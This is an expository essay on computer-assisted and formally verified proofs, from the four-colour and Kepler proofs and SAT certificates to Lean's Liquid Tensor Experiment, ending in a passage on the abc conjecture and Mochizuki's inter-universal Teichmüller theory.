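In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe showed that the smallest map needing more than four colours also cannot contain a country with four neighbours. If it had such a country, X, the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours after removing X. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for X. Otherwise they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around X. Kempe's method starts from the red neighbour and collects every country reachable through only red and blue countries. Swapping red and blue throughout this *chain*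 gives another valid colouring, because every country bordering the chain is green or yellow.

If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for X. If it does, the chain and X form a closed loop that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, and no chain of green and yellow countries can cross that loop. Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts at the green neighbour therefore turns that neighbour yellow, leaves the original yellow neighbour unchanged, and frees green for X.

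With five neighbours and four colours, one colour appears twice. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, red, green and yellow, in order. If the blue neighbour is not joined to the green one by a blue–green chain, or to the yellow one by a blue–yellow chain, a single swap frees blue. Otherwise both chains exist, and each forms a loop through X. The blue–green loop separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so a red–yellow swap can turn that red neighbour yellow. The blue–yellow loop separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so a red–green swap can turn it green. Kempe made both swaps and concluded that red was free.

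Either swap works alone. But the two loops can cross, since both contain blue countries, and in that case the first swap may turn some yellow countries in the blue–yellow loop red. That breaks the loop, and the red–green chain from the first red neighbour may now reach the green neighbour. The second swap then turns the green neighbour red, and X has no free colour. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890, eleven years after Kempe published. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* that, in general, a swap in one pair of colours alters the chains in other pairs, so the result of several swaps can be "quite chaotic".

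### Reducible configurations and an unavoidable list

Appel and Haken repaired Kempe's strategy by looking at clusters of countries. A *configuration* is a small cluster in which each country has a specified number of neighbours. It is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A list of configurations is *unavoidable* if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list in which every configuration is reducible therefore proves the theorem. Kempe had in effect used a very short list, a single country with at most five neighbours. That list is unavoidable, but he could not show that a country with exactly five neighbours is reducible.

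In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four countries, each with five neighbours, is reducible. The four countries all border one another, except for the two at the ends, which do not touch each other. A ring of six countries surrounds them. Proving reducibility means removing the diamond, colouring the rest of the map, and showing that every possible colouring of the ring either leaves colours for the diamond or can be changed by colour swaps into one that does. A ring of six has 31 colourings, if those that differ only in the names of the colours count as the same.

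Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, works through one of them, in which the ring has colours 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in order. Suppose D borders the sixth, first and second ring countries, A borders the second and third, and B borders the fifth and sixth. Each of A, B and D then borders countries coloured 1 and 2, so each needs colour 3 or 4. But A, B and D all border one another, so two colours are not enough.

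If the chain of 1s and 4s that starts at the first ring country does not reach the third, swapping 1 and 4 in it gives a ring that leaves colours for the diamond. If the chain does reach the third, it separates the second ring country from the fourth, fifth and sixth. Swapping 2 and 3 in the chain that starts at the second country then changes no other country in the ring. The ring becomes 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, which also leaves colours for the diamond.

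Appel and Haken used a computer to do this kind of checking for much larger clusters, which took about 1,200 hours. Thomas counts 1,476 configurations in their list, while Inoue and colleagues count 1,482. The rings in such proofs have up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has almost 200,000 colourings.

Appel and Haken showed that their list was unavoidable with a method of Heinrich Heesch's called *discharging*. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By the count above, the total is always 12. Fixed rules then move charge between nearby countries without changing the total, so some country must still have a positive charge at the end. With well-chosen rules, this can happen only if a configuration from the list lies close by. To prove this for their 487 rules, they checked by hand every possible arrangement of countries around a positively charged one.

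This manual part of the proof caused at least as much doubt as the computer's part. In 1986 Appel and Haken wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. They admitted that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail". Ulrich Schmidt spent a year on this part for his master's thesis, got through about 40 percent of the discharging argument and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected this and several other errors in a 1989 book.

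Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, report that they tried to read the proof in 1993, soon gave up, and decided it would be "easier, and more fun" to make their own. It took them a year. Their version has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They wrote out the discharging argument in a formal language, so that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. Thomas, who was one of the four, mentions that it runs to about 13,000 lines and that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to go through them by hand. Two of his students and a student in Slovenia wrote programs of their own, which confirmed the results. (Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof, which removed the need to trust these programs.)

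Thomas conceded that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible. But he thought a person working through the same number of cases was far more likely to make a mistake somewhere than different machines were to all make the same one. Schmidt's discovery supports him, since the error was in work people did by hand.

### Tymoczko's argument about surveyable proofs

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. He held that a traditional proof is convincing, surveyable and open to formalization, and that a mathematician who surveys it knows the theorem *a priori*, by reasoning alone. But he argued that nobody had surveyed, or could survey, the reducibility calculations. People believed the results because a computer had produced them, and their trust that the machine and its program had worked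 correctly depended on physics, engineering and past experience with computers. Yet mathematicians regarded the theorem as proved. Tymoczko concluded that either they were wrong or a proof may include something like an experiment, in which case at least one theorem is known partly by empirical means.

In 1980 Paul Teller rejected Tymoczko's premise that an argument must be surveyable to be a proof. Teller held that people survey an argument to check whether it is a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to check. This answers only part of Tymoczko's argument, because even if the concept of proof has not changed, people still rely on a machine to know that the four-colour theorem is true.

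Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, replied that by Tymoczko's reasoning, much of traditional mathematics is empirical too. Anyone who does a long calculation relies on memory, legible notes and not having made a mistake. To confirm that 30,031 = 59·509, most people have to work it out on paper, use a calculator or take somebody's word for it. If relying on a computer makes a proof empirical, so does relying on a person's arithmetic, and the four-colour proof is nothing new in this respect.

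Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that knowledge gained from a computer proof need not be empirical. People need eyesight to read a proof, but facts about eyesight are not among its premises. Similarly, he held, we may need our senses to get a result from a computer, but they need not be part of what justifies our belief in it. He thought people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this can extend to computers. The difficulty is that mathematicians did not simply accept the output. Thomas's students wrote the programs again and compared the results, much as scientists repeat a measurement. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the debate came to draw on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

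Detlefsen and Luker's reply is the most damaging of the three to Tymoczko's claim that the computer made the difference. The classification of finite simple groups was written by hand, and nobody had surveyed that either. The computer did change whether anybody understood the individual steps. A group theorist with doubts about part of the classification could usually ask somebody who knew that part, but nobody had followed the swaps for one of Appel and Haken's larger configurations. The mathematician Ian Stewart accepted the result but complained that it looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

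### Refereeing the Kepler proof

In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that depended even more on computers. It concerned Johannes Kepler's 1611 claim that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. An infinite packing has infinitely many balls, but in 1953 László Fejes Tóth outlined a way to reduce the problem to clusters of finitely many, and he later suggested using computers.

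In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales calls the result one of the hardest nonlinear optimization problems rigorously solved by computer. The calculations originally took about 2,000 hours. Many had to show that an inequality holds throughout a continuous range, which no computer can do by testing points one at a time. The programs therefore divided the range into small boxes and calculated upper and lower limits for each box that were guaranteed to enclose the true values despite rounding errors. According to *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, Ferguson returned to Ann Arbor for the last three months of the project to verify many of these inequalities.

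Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal assigned twelve referees, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. After several years they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computer work. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that the proof is hard to check because it contains a great many inequalities with "little internal structure", connected by a complicated tree of cases. A referee can usually tell from a proof's plan which steps are risky, but here the inequalities looked much alike.

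The *Annals* published the paper in 2005. According to the German survey *Geometrie der Zahlen. Ein Überblick* (2016), the paper appeared with a note that the referees were 99 percent convinced. The full proof filled an entire issue of the journal *Discrete and Computational Geometry* in 2006.

The referees were 99 percent certain of the proof, but their remaining doubt did not concern any particular step, so Hales had no specific gap to fill. By 2003 he was frustrated enough to start a project to write a formal proof and so "bypass the referees"; a large team completed it in 2014. The referees' caution turned out to be reasonable. While preparing a reorganized version of the proof for that project, Hales and his collaborators found that one of the published arguments was incomplete, although the theorem was true.

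### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Mathematicians designed the arguments in the four-colour and Kepler proofs and used computers to carry out the cases. For the Pythagorean triples problem, the computer also found most of the argument. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a complete triple. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

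They used a *satisfiability solver*, or SAT solver, which takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values of its variables that make the formula true. Their formula has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first part and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two conditions, called *clauses*. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the three variables to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false.

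For 7,824 the solver found a suitable division, and a computer can check it in a second. For 7,825 it had to rule out every division. Heule and colleagues first dropped any triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple, because one can always place that number last. They also put 2,520 in the first part, which they could do because the two parts are interchangeable. This left about 3,700 variables and 14,700 clauses. One program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the positions of a few well-chosen numbers, and another solved each case separately. The computation took two days on 800 processor cores.

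The result is a *certificate*, a long list of clauses ending in a contradiction. A separate and much simpler program checks each line. In an example from the paper, a is already known to be false, and the formula contains the clauses "a or b or not c", "a or c or d" and "b or c or not d". The next line of the certificate states that b is true. To check it, the program sets b to false. The first clause then forces c to be false, the second forces d to be true, and the third fails, so b must be true. Some lines, such as the one that fixes 2,520, don't follow from the formula in this way. For these, the program checks that adding the line cannot turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. The check does not depend on how the solver found a line, so a bug in the solver does no harm unless the checker misses the resulting error.

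The certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the case divisions. Anyone can use it to regenerate the rest in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. The proof also requires checking that the million cases cover every possibility. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check with a formally verified program. That program took 12 minutes to confirm that the cases were complete and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each of them was impossible.

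None of this guarantees that the formula expresses the original question. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) says that in such cases people must still be convinced that the encoding is right, that the program that writes it is right, and that the checker works. Nobody can formally guarantee that the encoding is right. But the program that writes the formula here is only 19 lines long, so it is much easier to survey than the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's proof of the classification.

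Issai Schur's problem, from the 1910s, is similar but concerns sums. The task is to find how far the whole numbers can be divided into k parts without putting a, b and a + b in the same part. For two parts the answer is 4. Since 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, the numbers 1 and 4 must go in one part and 2 in the other. Then 3 has to join 2, because 1 + 3 = 4, and 5 fits in neither part, because it equals both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. For five parts the answer is 160. The proof, described in *Schur Number Five* (2017), is over two petabytes long, ten times the size of the previous one. Checking it with formally verified software took about 36 years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

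### What a reader learns from a certificate

A reader who trusts the checker and the encoding learns that the theorem is true, but Heule and colleagues describe the argument itself as "a giant heap of random information". Dividing the reading among many people, as group theorists did, would not help much. Each of the million cases takes up about 200 megabytes, as much text as a couple of hundred long novels, and someone who read one would learn only that one particular arrangement fails.

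The solver's output yielded one short explanation. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. Anyone can follow this, but the only known proof that those four numbers must be placed this way is a huge search through cases. Heule and colleagues also learned something reusable about solvers, though it reveals little about Pythagorean triples. Better rules for choosing how to split the problem cut the expected computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000.

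The four-colour proof taught mathematicians more, because people had designed the framework around its calculations. Discharging has become a standard tool in graph theory, and Thomas's student Tom Fowler extended the 1997 proof to settle a different conjecture. Still, some dissatisfaction has lasted for fifty years, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

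That article is about a proof by Inoue and colleagues, which relies even more heavily on computers. It has 8,202 configurations, which the authors think "no human needs to look at". But it also contains a new idea that people can understand. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one place where a map could be simplified, whereas this one shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map. They occur even in large flat regions, where discharging leaves no positive charge. This makes it possible to colour maps much faster. *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) improves the method further, so that the time needed is now proportional to the number of countries.

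No one knows whether the theorem about 7,825 has a proof that would teach people as much. Heule and colleagues ask whether a human-readable proof exists or whether checking an enormous number of cases is the best possible method. They suspect that a similar limit exists for any number of parts. They also raise the possibility that each number of parts has only proofs like theirs, and that these proofs grow so quickly that the standard axioms of mathematics could not prove the general statement.

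## Having a computer check every step of a proof, 2000 to 2022

A simple program can check the certificate for the Pythagorean triples problem because every line is a short clause about variables that are true or false. Most mathematics doesn't fit that format, but proof assistants such as Lean can check formal proofs about groups, maps or real numbers. Between 2000 and 2022, four teams used such software to check four long or difficult proofs. The last team checked a proof whose author was not sure it was right.

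### Statements as types

In the proof assistants Lean and Coq (now called Rocq), every object has a *type*. The number 5, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. Programmers use types to catch mistakes such as adding 1 to the value "true". Gonthier (2008) explains in *Formal Proof* how the same mechanism can check proofs. A statement counts as a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type, so the software checks a proof by checking that it has that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

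The Lean code below sets out a proof that for every number n there is a larger prime. As in the formal version of Euclid's proof described earlier, the prime is the smallest divisor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1.

```lean
theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  let p := Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1)
  have is_prime : Nat.Prime p := sorry
  have is_larger : n < p := sorry
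  exact ⟨p, is_larger, is_prime⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that for every natural number n there exists (∃) a p such that n < p and (∧) p is prime. The second line defines p. The next two state the claims that p is prime and that it is larger than n. The last line combines p with these two facts, as the theorem requires.

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so an author can confirm that a plan works before carrying it out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already has a theorem that can replace the first `sorry`, namely that the smallest divisor above 1 of any number other than 1 is prime. Euclid's argument fills in the second, because a prime p no larger than n would divide both n! and n! + 1, which is impossible.

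People seldom write every detail of a proof themselves. They use *tactics*, programs that do routine algebra or search for a proof. A tactic has to produce a complete proof object, which the proof assistant's small kernel then checks step by step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore calls tactics untrusted code. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The Pythagorean triples proof also paired a complicated solver with a simple checker.

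### What a successful check leaves open

If the kernel is sound, a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still need to know which axioms the author used, whether the kernel is sound, and whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

The axioms are the easiest to deal with. If an author added an axiom that contradicts the others, any statement would follow. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms: one makes equivalent statements equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one allows equivalent objects to be treated as the same. If a `sorry` remains in the proof, the list includes it as an extra axiom.

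Kernels are small enough for experts to study closely. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is only a few hundred lines long and has ten rules of inference. People can also check a proof with several independently written kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of Lean kernels, shows that by November 2026 at least ten besides the official one had accepted all of Mathlib. These kernels are written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and C#, and are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake. But if the rules themselves had a flaw, every kernel that followed them correctly would share it.

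No program can compare a statement with what somebody meant by it, but software can reduce how much people have to read. Comparator, a tool launched in June 2026, starts from a short trusted file containing only the statement and its definitions. According to Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, it checks that a submitted proof proves that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. It can also run a second kernel. Comparator runs the submission in isolation because a malicious proof could otherwise change how Lean interprets a theorem, according to the Lean manual. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026) describes an AI-written proof of the odd-order theorem that passed this test in July 2026, against a statement written independently of the project.

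Somebody still has to read the short file. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give an example of how manageable this can be. Their formal statement concerns balls of radius 1. For every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

N such balls have N/r³ times the volume of a sphere of radius r. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18, or about 74 percent, plus c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, which leaves the maximum density Kepler claimed. A reader can therefore confirm that the bound implies Kepler's claim without reading the proof.

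### The four-colour, odd-order and Kepler proofs

| Theorem | Proof assistant | Years | People | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Coq | 2000–2005 | Georges Gonthier, with Benjamin Werner | 633 configurations, the largest with about 20 million cases each |
| Odd-order theorem | Coq | 2006–2012 | 15 authors | More than 150,000 lines |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light and Isabelle | 2003–2014 | 22 authors | More than 23,000 inequalities, checked in about 5,000 processor-hours |
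| Main theorem of liquid vector spaces | Lean | 2020–2022 | About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists | Several thousand definitions, mostly from Mathlib |

Gonthier at first meant only to test how far proof assistants had come. In 2000 he proved part of the 1997 four-colour program correct. But to tell whether he had proved the right thing about it, he would have to formalize the whole theorem.

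The huge calculations turned out to be the easy part, and took a few months of part-time work. Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that its positive answers are always right. Running the program on each of the 633 configurations then proves that it is reducible.

Gonthier spent a few years on the maps. Published proofs rely on pictures for facts such as the one Kempe used, that a closed loop of countries separates the inside from the outside. Gonthier replaced the pictures with *hypermaps*. A hypermap has a dot in each corner of each country and three operations that move from one dot to another around the same country, around the same meeting point, or across a border. A connected map can be drawn on a plane or a sphere exactly when the numbers of countries, meeting points and borders add up to the number of dots plus 2. A cube,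 for instance, has 6 faces, 8 corners and 12 edges, which add up to 26, and it has 24 dots, four on each face. Gonthier proved that this equation is equivalent to a version of the inside–outside principle for hypermaps, which as far as he knew was a new result.

By then he had proved a theorem about hypermaps, but readers had to study 5,000 lines of definitions to understand what it meant. So he then proved the theorem for ordinary regions of the plane, whose definitions take only about 140 lines, most of them about the real numbers.

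The proof of the odd-order theorem involves no long calculations, but it draws on a great deal of algebra. In Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, an article for Microsoft Research, Gonthier recalls that his colleagues thought he had "delusions of grandeur" when he proposed formalizing it. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 250 pages of the two main sources became about 40,000 lines of Coq. Most of the remaining code is general theory that other projects can use. The team had to correct or rephrase a few arguments, but they confirmed the theorem. They added no axioms to Coq, and one file restates the theorem in bare logic for readers who don't want to learn the library's notation.

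Hales's project, called Flyspeck, formalized a new version of the proof rather than the one the referees had been unable to check fully. Every new concept in a formal proof needs its own library of lemmas, so the team rewrote the argument around a small number of concepts and revised it as they went. They corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found a bug in the program that had listed the possible counterexamples for the original proof. The bug had not affected that proof, but it caused an early draft of the new one to miss two cases. Hales and colleagues note that they verified only the new proof and cannot vouch for the original.

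Hales and colleagues checked the list of possible counterexamples to the Kepler conjecture in Isabelle and the rest of the proof in HOL Light, so somebody had to translate one statement between the two by hand. They considered this translation the most likely place for a mistake, though it required no mathematical reasoning.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Few mathematicians doubted these three theorems by the time the formal proofs were finished. By contrast, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of the most respected mathematicians in the world, was not certain that a proof of his own was right. He had worked it out almost entirely in his head during a week in July 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021). He was badly hungover on the Friday but finished the proof anyway, because he doubted he could rebuild the argument in his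 mind after the weekend.

The theorem belongs to *condensed mathematics*, which Scholze was developing with Dustin Clausen as a replacement for the usual theory of topological spaces. Every number between 0 and 1 can be written as an infinite sequence of decimal digits. The set of all such sequences is a kind of dust, in which no continuous path joins two different sequences. Treating 0.0999… and 0.1000…, and all similar pairs, as the same number turns the dust into a continuous line. Condensed mathematics describes every space by the ways in which such dust maps into it. This makes much of the algebra easier, but Scholze and Clausen still had to show that the approach works for analysis over the real numbers.

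That depends on *Ext groups*, the first of which measures the ways to build a larger object from two given ones. Two groups of order 2, for example, can form either a cyclic group of order 4 or the group of half-turns of the cube described earlier. Scholze and Clausen's theorem states that for certain pairs of real vector spaces all the Ext groups are zero, so the two spaces can be combined only in the obvious way.

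On 5 December 2020 Scholze, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, publicly asked for a formal proof of a new theorem, writing that "being 99.9% sure is not enough." He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the existing proof, and as far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped short of it. He had once had a proof of another conjecture that satisfied some top mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal mistake. He also expected people to use the new theorem without ever reading its proof, so an error might remain undetected.

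Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project. Their paper *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) explains how `sorry` let contributors divide the work. An early line of code stated, with `sorry` in place of a proof, that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, a setting in which many standard algebraic tools are available. Others could use those tools immediately while someone worked on the missing proof. Contributors chose pieces that suited their expertise, and Lean kept track of how the pieces fitted together. Group theorists had divided the classification in a similar way but had to trust each other's parts.

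On 29 May 2021 the team finished the part that worried Scholze most, and on 14 July 2022 they completed the whole theorem. An incorrect definition of Ext could have made the result worthless. If the definition always gave zero, for example, the theorem would be trivially true. The team therefore added examples that readers can use to test the definitions. One shows that when both objects are the cyclic group of order n, the first Ext group has n elements. For n = 2 it distinguishes the two groups of order 4, which a definition that always gave zero could not do. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) points out that such tests leave readers to infer what the theorem is about, and Commelin and Topaz agree that nobody can prove that a definition matches an idea.

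The project also simplified the proof. One step of Scholze's version relied on a result from stable homotopy theory, a difficult branch of topology. In a June 2021 blog post, he reported that Commelin had found a simpler explicit construction that could replace that result.

Scholze also wrote that when he issued the challenge he had not understood why his argument worked. The spaces in the theorem measure size in an unusual way. In a two-dimensional example, the size of the point (x, y) is √|x| + √|y|. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them has size √½ + √½, or about 1.41. The set of points of size at most 1 is therefore not *convex*, because a convex set contains every line segment between two of its points. This makes many standard methods of analysis unusable.

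Scholze's proof used series with whole-number coefficients, much like decimal expansions, instead of working directly with real numbers. In 2020 he did not know whether this detour was necessary or only reflected his habits as a number theorist. To formalize the proof, the team needed Gordan's lemma, a result about convex shapes and points with whole-number coordinates. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week coding the lemma. This made Scholze realize that the detour turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

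Commelin and Topaz quote Scholze as saying that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, and that he thought readers would have the same difficulty. Lean kept track of the details, so people could think about one part at a time. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, admitted in *Various Math Items* that he had first taken the challenge for a clever plot to make other people work through the proof. He had not expected the computer check to succeed, but it did. Preparing the proof for a computer also made people examine it closely, as he had thought it would and as Gonthier had found with the four-colour theorem.

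However, the people who gained the understanding were the ones doing this work. Someone who just runs the finished code learns only that the theorem is true. Commelin and Topaz note that even a contributor did not need to understand the whole project. The check also did little to make Scholze and Clausen's concepts easier to learn. In May 2026 Quanta Magazine still described them as powerful but complicated, and Scholze was not sure how widely mathematicians would adopt them.

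## The abc conjecture and Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory

Specialists have found condensed mathematics hard to learn, but they have had much more trouble with inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted his theory in August 2012 in four papers totaling about 500 pages. He says it proves the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers that takes only school arithmetic to understand.

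### The conjecture

The *radical* of a whole number is the product of the different primes that divide it. Since 72 = 2³·3², its radical is 2·3 = 6. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the radical of the product abc, written rad(abc).

The radical is usually much larger than c. For 4 + 127 = 131 it is 2·127·131 = 33,274. But for 1 + 8 = 9 the product is 72, so the radical is only 6, which is less than 9. The *quality* of a triple is log c divided by log rad(abc), which is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c. The triple 1 + 8 = 9 has a quality of about 1.23. The highest quality anyone has found belongs to a triple discovered by Eric Reyssat:

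2 + 3¹⁰·109 = 23⁵

Written out, this is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. The radical is 2·3·109·23 = 15,042, and the quality is about 1.63.

In 1985 Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser conjectured that for every ε above 0, only finitely many triples have a quality above 1 + ε. *Note on the Exceptional Set in the ABC Conjecture* (2026) gives the equivalent statement that for every ε above 0 there is a constant K such that every triple satisfies c ≤ K·rad(abc)^(1+ε).

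The ε can be tiny but not zero, because infinitely many triples have a quality above 1. One such family is 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, for any positive integer n. The middle number is divisible by 8, but its radical includes the factor 2 only once, so the radical is at most a quarter of 9ⁿ − 1. The number 9ⁿ adds only a factor of 3, so the radical of the whole product is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1, which is less than 9ⁿ. For example, n = 1 gives 1 + 8 = 9, and n = 3 gives 1 + 728 = 729, which has radical 546 and a quality of only about 1.05.

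Mathematicians have long known that high-quality triples are rare. Among triples with c below 10¹⁸, about 14.5 million have a quality above 1, but only 160 have a quality above 1.4. *The abc conjecture is true almost always* (2025) gives a short argument for this rarity. The product of the radicals of ab, ac and bc is rad(abc)², because each prime dividing abc appears in it twice. If rad(abc) is less than c, this product is less than c², so at least one of the three radicals is less than c^(2/3). Very few numbers of a given size share the same radical, and any two members of a triple determine the third. So the number of triples with rad(abc) less than c and c up to N is at most roughly N^(2/3), out of a total that grows like N². *On the exceptional set in the abc conjecture* (2025) lowers the exponent from 2/3 to about 0.659 for the triples that matter to the conjecture. This bound still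 doesn't rule out infinitely many exceptions, as the conjecture would.

Results that cover all but finitely many triples are much weaker. The best one cited by Bernert, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Bounds on the exceptional set in the abc conjecture*, is by Cameron Stewart and Kunrui Yu, who proved that the radical is nearly always at least about (log c)³. If c has 100 digits, that guarantees a radical of about 8 digits, while the conjecture predicts close to 100. (On 7 December 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full conjecture, found with the AI system Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026).)

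### Fermat's Last Theorem and Szpiro's conjecture

A strong enough version of abc gives a very short proof of most of Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. These three powers form a triple, and their radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. If no triple has a quality of 2 or more, then zⁿ is less than (z³)² = z⁶, so n is at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s.

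The abc conjecture itself gives no explicit limit on quality, so it implies Fermat's theorem only for all n beyond some unknown point. It would also give a new proof of Faltings's theorem that a large class of equations have only finitely many rational solutions. Fesenko (2016), in *Fukugen*, attributes the conjecture's fascination to the way it combines addition with multiplication, the only operation needed to define primes.

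Oesterlé and Masser arrived at abc while trying to understand an earlier conjecture by Lucien Szpiro about *elliptic curves*, and Mochizuki's argument also uses these curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where 4a³ + 27b² is not zero. Its *discriminant* is −16(4a³ + 27b²). The equation usually still describes an elliptic curve when we work with remainders after division by a prime. The primes for which it doesn't are the curve's *bad primes*. If the equation is in its simplest form, these are the primes that divide the discriminant. In the easiest case, the *conductor* is the product of the bad primes. It is related to the discriminant much as a radical is to a number.

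Szpiro conjectured that for every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that the size of the discriminant is at most K times the conductor to the power 6 + ε. The curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b) connects this conjecture to a triple a + b = c. Its discriminant is 16(abc)², and its conductor is rad(abc), apart from powers of 2. For 1 + 8 = 9, the discriminant is 16·72² = 82,944, or 2¹⁰·3⁴, and the bad primes are 2 and 3.

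Szpiro's conjecture therefore implies that (abc)² is at most about rad(abc)⁶. If a, b and c are all of similar size, (abc)² is about c⁶, so c is at most about rad(abc), as the abc conjecture predicts. If a is tiny, as in 1 + 8 = 9, the conclusion is weaker. A modified version of Szpiro's conjecture avoids this weakness by measuring the curve with a quantity that is always comparable to c⁶, and is equivalent to the abc conjecture.

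### Anabelian geometry

Mochizuki was already well known in 2012 for his work in *anabelian geometry*, the study of how far a number field or curve can be recovered from its group of symmetries. A number field is a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the rational numbers. One example is the set of all numbers r + s√2 with r and s rational. Swapping √2 and −√2 preserves addition and multiplication, so it is a symmetry of this field. The *absolute Galois group* of a number field combines the symmetries of all the larger fields that one can build from it in this way.

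By a theorem of Neukirch, Ikeda and Uchida, two number fields with the same absolute Galois group are themselves the same, even though a group has only one operation and a field has two. Alexander Grothendieck asked whether a *hyperbolic curve*, such as an elliptic curve with one point removed, is similarly determined by its *fundamental group*, which combines Galois symmetries with information about the curve's shape. Fesenko, an advocate of IUT who treats its proof of abc as established, credits Mochizuki with proving Grothendieck's conjecture and generalizations of it in 1995. Other specialists also thought highly of Mochizuki's earlier work.

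These theorems compare two objects, but Mochizuki later developed what he called *mono-anabelian* geometry, which starts from one group and gives a procedure for constructing the field or curve it came from. In 2008 he showed how to reconstruct a number field from the fundamental group of a suitable curve.

Such a procedure has to treat the group as abstract, ignoring what its elements do. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians who hope to formalize the theory in Lean, illustrates this with permutations. Given only the multiplication table for the permutations of five objects, one can work out which elements swap two objects and leave the rest alone. This is impossible for six objects, because the group has a symmetry that exchanges those single swaps with the permutations that swap three pairs at once.

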